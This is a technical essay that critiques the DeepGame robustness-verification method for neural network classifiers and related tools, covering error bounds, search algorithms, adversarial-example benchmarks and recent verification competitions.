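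With τ = 0.2, the grid inputs are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The smallest margins are 0.2, at 0.4 and 0.6, so the condition just holds. The nearest adversarial grid input is 0.6, at a distance of 0.4, so by the theorem the radius is between 0.3 and 0.4. The true radius is 0.3, equal to the lower bound.

A finer grid does not guarantee a correct interval. With τ = 0.07, the grid inputs to the right of the original are 0.27, 0.34, 0.41, 0.48, 0.55 and so on. At 0.48 the margin is only 0.04, so the condition fails. The nearest adversarial grid input is 0.55, so applying the formula anyway would give an interval from 0.315 to 0.35, which does not contain the true radius of 0.3. The network misclassifies inputs between 0.5 and 0.515, but their nearest grid input is 0.48, which it classifies correctly.

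Making τ smaller still does not guarantee the condition. Two neighbouring grid inputs on opposite sides of the boundary are τ apart, and each must be at least τ/2 from the boundary, so the boundary must lie exactly midway between them. The same is true of L∞ with any number of values, and a real network would meet this requirement only by coincidence.

For L1 and L2 with two or more values, the condition cannot hold for neighbouring grid inputs in different classes. Suppose one input is in class A and the other in class B. For the condition to hold, the difference between the confidences in A and B would have to change by at least 2h · (L(A) + L(B)) from one input to the other. But the inputs are τ apart, so the Lipschitz constants limit the change to τ · (L(A) + L(B)), which is smaller because 2h is larger than τ. For example, with 784 values and the L2 distance, 2h is 28 times τ.

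So in L1 or L2, the condition can hold throughout a region only if every grid input in the region has the same class. Theorem 1 can then help to show that the region is safe. Wu and colleagues mainly present the theorem as a way to estimate the distance to an adversarial example that the game has found. The theorem is true, but it can never be used this way in L1 or L2, because its condition fails when the region contains such an example.

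### What survives

Requiring the margin only at grid inputs near the original still gives a useful lower bound. A grid input fails if the network misclassifies it or its margin is too small for the condition. The lower bound is the distance from the original to the nearest failing grid input, minus half a cell. Any image closer to the original than this is within half a cell of a grid input that doesn't fail, so the network classifies the image correctly.

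In the example with τ = 0.07, the nearest failure is 0.48, at a distance of 0.28. Margins only grow in the other direction. Subtracting 0.035 certifies a radius of 0.245. The adversarial grid input at 0.55 is 0.35 away, so the true radius is between 0.245 and 0.35. This interval is wider than the theorem's formula would give, but it contains the true radius. Smaller steps do help here. With τ = 0.01, the nearest failure is 0.5, where the margin is zero, and the certified radius rises to 0.295.

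If the smallest Lipschitz constant one could prove for each class were 10 instead of 1, the same grid with τ = 0.01 would certify 0.255. A finer grid would offset the larger constant but require checking more inputs.

The grid is unnecessary for this network. Dividing the original input's margin of 0.6 by the combined rate of 2 gives the exact radius of 0.3, because the confidences change at the maximum rate all the way to the boundary. The grid is useful when a network's confidence changes more slowly than its Lipschitz constant allows, because checking the margin again further out extends the certified distance.

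### How later work states the condition

Wu's 2020 thesis repeats the theorem with the same requirement at every grid input, in both the main chapter on the game and the appendix of proofs. Huang's talk slides, *Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, give it in the same form. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) and the abstract of the original paper describe the error as bounded under the assumption of Lipschitz continuity. The step of 0.07 shows that this assumption alone does not guarantee the half-cell bound.

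In the group's extension to video, *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (Wu and Kwiatkowska, 2019), Player I chooses among optical flows, which record the apparent motion between one frame and the next. The paper states the same half-cell error bound but requires a sufficient margin only at the original input. This condition is much easier to satisfy, but it is too weak to guarantee the bound. In the one-value example, it would allow any step up to 0.6 / 2 = 0.3. A step of 0.07 is therefore allowed, but the interval given by the bound does not contain the true radius.

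All these versions also need a valid Lipschitz constant, which Wu names as the key potential limitation of the approach. If the constant is too small, the method can overstate the safe radius. In the example, wrongly using 0.1 instead of 1 would make the original input's margin appear to guarantee a radius of 3, and every possible input would count as safe. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports this kind of failure in DeepAgn, a later verification tool that also relies on a Lipschitz constant. DeepAgn returned a false safe radius when the constant was set to 0.1. With values of 1 or more it found the exact radius, though larger constants took more iterations.

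## Computing the bounds: results and later methods

The game tree is far too large to search completely, even for a small image, so DeepGame computes upper and lower bounds on the value of the game. Each adversarial example it finds gives an upper bound, and ruling out a set of moves can raise the lower bound. The user can stop the search at any time and use the current bounds.

### Searching from above and below

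For the upper bound, Wu and colleagues keep SafeCV's Monte Carlo tree search but change how it selects branches. A branch's score is now the radius d of the region divided by the average distance of the plays through that branch, plus the same exploration term as before. With d = 200 and an average distance of 100, the first term is 2, where SafeCV's reward would be 0.01. This makes the differences between branches large enough to guide the search even on large photographs. The search also picks branches at random in proportion to their scores, instead of always taking the highest.

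DeepGame uses A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest routes, to compute the lower bound in the cooperative game. A* keeps a list of the images it has reached and always continues from the one with the lowest estimated total distance, which is the distance from the original so far plus an estimate of the distance left to a misclassified image. DeepGame estimates the distance left by dividing the image's confidence margin by the sum of two Lipschitz constants, the one for the image's class and the largest one among the rival classes. No misclassified image can be closer than that, so the estimate is never too high.

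For example, in the one-value network from the previous section, the confidences are 1 − x and x, the Lipschitz constants add up to 2, and the original input is 0.2. With τ = 0.2, the first move leads to 0 or 0.4. At 0 the margin is 1, so the estimated total is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. At 0.4 the margin is 0.2, so the total is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A* continues from 0.4 and reaches 0.6, which the network misclassifies, at a distance of 0.4. The only other candidate has an estimated total of 0.7, so the search ends.

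A* never looks between the grid inputs, so a claim about all inputs still needs the half-cell correction and the margin condition behind it.

The method is sound for L1 but needs more care for L2, because L2 distances cannot simply be added when steps change different values. Suppose the search has changed one value by 0.3, and the nearest adversarial example from there requires changing another value by 0.4. The method estimates the total distance as 0.7, but that example is only 0.5 from the original, so A* could pass over it and return one at 0.6. Wu and colleagues also raise the lower bound each time the search completes a level of the tree, on the grounds that all images on a level are equally far from the original. This does not hold in L2, where four steps on different pixels cover a distance of 2τ and four steps on the same pixel cover 4τ. It is unclear whether either problem affected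 the published figures.

In the competitive game, Player I tries to choose the feature where the network is hardest to fool, and DeepGame uses alpha-beta pruning, a method from chess programs. In the earlier photograph of a cat, suppose the search has already established that fooling the network takes 4 changed pixels in the trees. If it then finds an adversarial example with 3 changed pixels in the sky, it can drop the sky, because Player I would never choose it over the trees. The best figure so far, 4, is a lower bound on feature robustness, and the search later raises this bound to 5 when it examines the grass. Pruning avoids work on weak features, but to establish that a feature requires 4 pixels, the search must still rule out every smaller change within it.

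### How far apart the bounds stayed

For an MNIST image of a 4, the upper bound reached an L2 distance of 2.84 and the lower bound 0.012. The upper bound is about the same as turning eight pixels from black to white. The lower bound allows one pixel to change by three grey levels out of 255, or nine pixels by one level each. The nearest adversarial example could be at any distance between the two bounds, which differ by a factor of more than 200.

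Wu and colleagues describe everything within 0.012 as absolutely safe, but that radius needs the half-cell correction. With a step of one grey level, half a cell measures 0.055 in L2, so subtracting it would leave nothing. Dividing the original image's margin by the sum of the Lipschitz constants might have given a better bound. If the margin was close to 1, this bound would be at least 0.012 whenever the constants add up to 83 or less, and it would cover all inputs without correction.

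The competitive game gave a narrower interval on a CIFAR-10 image of a ship. Wu and colleagues divided the image into ten features according to how strongly each pixel affected the network's output. Over three rounds of tree search, the upper bound on feature robustness fell from 2.38 to 1.94 and then 1.75, and the hardest feature changed each time. Wu and colleagues report a lower bound of 0.48 in one place and 0.56 in another. These are compatible, since a feature that is safe up to 0.56 is also safe up to 0.48. For three of the ten features, changing a single value was enough to cause an error.

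Wu and colleagues also tested a "speed limit 70" sign from GTSRB, a German collection of traffic-sign photographs. Changing a single pixel produced an adversarial example in five of the sign's ten features, but the tree search found none in at least one of the others. They count this as a win for Player I and call the feature robust. An unsuccessful random search is weak evidence of robustness, and only a completed lower-bound search could prove it.

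A round of tree search typically took minutes. A round of A* also took minutes at first but could take hours as the tree expanded. In a scaling test on the MNIST image, Wu and colleagues increased the number of features that could be changed from 2 to 10, while keeping the limit at 10 rounds of tree search and 1,000 of A*. The gap between the bounds widened as they added features.

A rough count shows why. Suppose the two relevant Lipschitz constants add up to 20 in L2, which would be low for a real network. The confidence margin is at most 1, and half the diagonal of a grid cell is 14τ for 784 pixels. The margin condition therefore requires 14τ × 20 ≤ 1, or about 280 steps per pixel, which gives around 10¹⁹²⁰ grid inputs. This grid would be finer than the images' own 255 grey-level steps, so testing every possible MNIST-sized image would take fewer runs of the network. A search that stays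 near the original visits far fewer images, but up to 1,568 are one step away and about 1.2 million are two steps away. Wu and colleagues prove that the time to solve the game is polynomial in d/τ but exponential in the number of input values.

### Limiting the number of pixels

The half-cell argument fails for L0, and the group developed a separate method for that measure. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2018) presents this method, which does not use a game. It tests all single pixels, then all pairs, then all triples. For each set, it tries a few values per pixel and records which combination lowers the network's confidence in the original class the most. It runs these images through the network in large batches on a graphics processor. The tool was originally called L0-TRE, and Wu calls it DeepTRE in her thesis.

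If the most damaging pair of pixels does not change the class, the lower bound rises to 2. For the upper bound, the method applies the most damaging changes one after another until the class changes, then undoes any that were unnecessary.

The approach suits L0 because only two or three pixels vary at a time, so a grid over their values stays manageable. But the number of pixel sets grows quickly with their size. A standard MNIST image has about 307,000 pairs and 80 million triples. The group used triples only on images reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, which have 1.2 million triples.

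On the reduced image that they chose as the worst case, the first round gave a lower bound of 1 and an upper bound of 27. The second round raised the lower bound to 2 and reduced the upper bound to 3. The new lower bound rules out two-pixel changes, and L0 counts whole pixels, so the nearest adversarial example is at a distance of exactly 3. Across 5,300 reduced images, the average estimate was 1.97 after the first round and 2.1 at the end.

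However, the proof behind the lower bound has a gap. Suppose a network gives three classes confidences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Changing pixel A produces 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, which leaves the class the same. Changing pixel B produces 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, which changes the class. The method checks only A, because it causes the larger drop in the first class's confidence, and concludes that no single pixel can change the class. This error is possible only with more than two classes, and MNIST has ten. Checking the class of every changed image would fix it and take little extra computation, because the method has already run the network on all of them. The guarantee also depends on a Lipschitz constant to cover the values between those tried.

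Ruan and colleagues used the same tool to compare seven MNIST networks and found that some with higher test accuracy were less robust. They also tested five large photograph classifiers on a single image. AlexNet was the weakest, with a figure of 2 pixels, and VGG16 the strongest, with 15. They stopped after testing changes to single pixels, so the proven lower bound could not exceed 1. The figure of 15 mostly reflects how hard it was to find an adversarial example.

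### DeepGame as an attack

The upper-bound search can also be used purely as an attack. Wu and colleagues compared six tools on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, with a limit of ten minutes. They trained one network for each dataset and counted the pixels each tool changed, so their comparison is much better than the one in the SafeCV paper.

| Tool | MNIST: pixels | MNIST: seconds | CIFAR-10: pixels | CIFAR-10: seconds |
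|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 13.02 | 180.79 | 3.52 | 157.72 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |
| JSMA | 33.86 | 3.16 | 19.61 | 0.79 |

DeepGame made the smallest changes on MNIST and came second on CIFAR-10, behind the much faster L0-TRE. It used A* instead of tree search, with the estimate of the remaining distance multiplied by a constant. This draws the search towards images with small margins, where errors are more likely, but it means A* no longer gives a lower bound. The guarantee does not apply either, because the step was τ = 1, which turns a value fully on or off, and the measure was L0. Since both players cooperate, the tool is essentially a greedy pixel search in this test.

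I would not read much into DeepGame's lead over Carlini and Wagner's attack.

The settings limited that attack to 100 iterations, and a longer run might have found closer examples. The averages are also given without success rates and cover only the adversarial examples each tool produced. DeepGame searched only up to 30 changed pixels, so an image that required more changes would be left out of its average but could raise JSMA's.

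SafeCV did worse on MNIST than the 14.1 reported in its own paper, but the networks and settings were different. On CIFAR-10, the new average of 9.19 pixels is close to the original "9 values", so the original figure may also have counted pixels. If so, Carlini and Wagner's attack was clearly better there too.

### Video and text

For video, Wu and Kwiatkowska applied the cooperative game to optical flow in a tool called DeepVideo. They tested a network that combines VGG16 with a recurrent network, which carries information from one frame to the next. On a clip of a hammer throw, the upper bound was 5,670.31 in L2 after 20 rounds, and the lower bound was 52.95 after 1,000 rounds of A*. The upper bound was again more than 100 times the lower bound.

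DeepVideo replaces tree search with a gradient search for the upper bound. It estimates the gradient by changing each pixel in turn, which takes about 30 minutes per frame. For the lower bound, its A* adds the same constant to every candidate instead of an estimate based on the margin. The constant does not affect the order in which candidates are explored, so the search works outwards from the original. This avoids the L2 problem in DeepGame's estimate but loses the guidance that the estimate provided. Wu and Kwiatkowska say the lower bound covers all inputs, but it too needs the half-cell correction.

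They got a much higher lower bound, 548.68 after only 10 rounds, by allowing only brightness changes that affect a whole frame equally. This leaves one choice per frame instead of one per pixel. Raising every pixel of a 224-by-224 frame by one unit already covers a distance of 224, so 548.68 is a smaller change than it sounds.

For text, the group kept the tree search but dropped the grid. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, studied networks that classify film reviews and news stories. These networks represent each word as a list of numbers, and the safe radius is a distance between these lists. To find the upper bound, Monte Carlo tree search replaces one word, then two, and so on, while a filter keeps the sentence grammatical. In one example, swapping one country's name for another changed a story's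 classification from science and technology to "World".

For the lower bound, they adapted two existing tools that use linear relaxation, which encloses each unit's output between two straight lines. For example, if a ReLU unit's input x lies between −1 and 3, its output lies between 0 and 0.75(x + 1). Combining such lines layer by layer gives straight-line limits on the network's final scores. If the lower limit for the original class stays above the upper limit for every other class throughout a region, the whole region is safe. This method requires no Lipschitz constant and leaves no gaps between grid points. However, the limits can be loose. At x = 0, the upper line gives 0.75 but the true output is 0, and such errors build up from layer to layer.

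For some reviews, this proved that replacing any single word with any other could not change the classification. La Malfa and colleagues also used the safe radius to explain predictions, since a prediction depends heavily on a word with a small radius. They argue that the safe radius can capture curved class boundaries, unlike LIME, a popular explanation method that fits a simple model around one input.

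### Verification in 2025 and 2026

The leading verifier today, α,β-CROWN, also relies on linear relaxation. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems, giving 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and deducting 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN came first, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. None of the seven teams describes using a game or Monte Carlo tree search. Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced the next competition for July 2026 in Lisbon.

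A different kind of tree search, branch and bound, is common, though, and both α,β-CROWN and PyRAT use it. When the straight-line limits are too loose to settle a question, the verifier splits the problem in two, either by dividing the input region or by treating a ReLU unit's positive and negative cases separately. The limits are tighter on each part, and the verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every part safe or found a counterexample. Each node covers infinitely many images, rather than one as in DeepGame's tree, so a finished tree is a proof for the whole region, with no half-cell correction.

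The competition networks range from 100 parameters to the 138 million of VGG16, and still include the collision-avoidance networks from the Reluplex paper, at 13,000 parameters each. The VGG16 figure should be read with some caution, because some of its problems allow changes to only a single pixel, and a network's inclusion in the competition does not mean that the tools solved its problems. Newer designs are also hard to verify. For one set of problems, the α,β-CROWN team shrank vision transformers, a more recent type of image classifier, to two or three layers, and the task was to verify them against changes of one grey level per value.

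The methods differ greatly in what they need to know about the network:

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| SafeCV | predicted class |
| DeepGame, tree search with SIFT features | predicted class |
| DeepGame, A* lower bound | confidences and Lipschitz constants |
| DeepTRE | confidences, and a Lipschitz constant for the guarantee |
| La Malfa and colleagues, upper bound | confidences |
| La Malfa and colleagues, lower bound | architecture and weights |
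| α,β-CROWN | architecture and weights |
| SobolBox | outputs only |

SobolBox, which came last in the competition, is the closest to SafeCV in this respect. It samples inputs evenly across the region and refines the most extreme results. Its counterexamples are real. Its team describes its "safe" verdicts as high-confidence but unsound.

Wu and colleagues call DeepGame mainly black-box because it needs only the network's outputs and a Lipschitz constant. But outputs alone cannot establish a valid constant, since they could change sharply between any two tested inputs. The tools Wu and colleagues suggest for estimating the constant include FastLin and CROWN, the forerunner of α,β-CROWN, and both require the network's architecture and weights. Anyone with that access can also use these tools to compute a lower bound directly.
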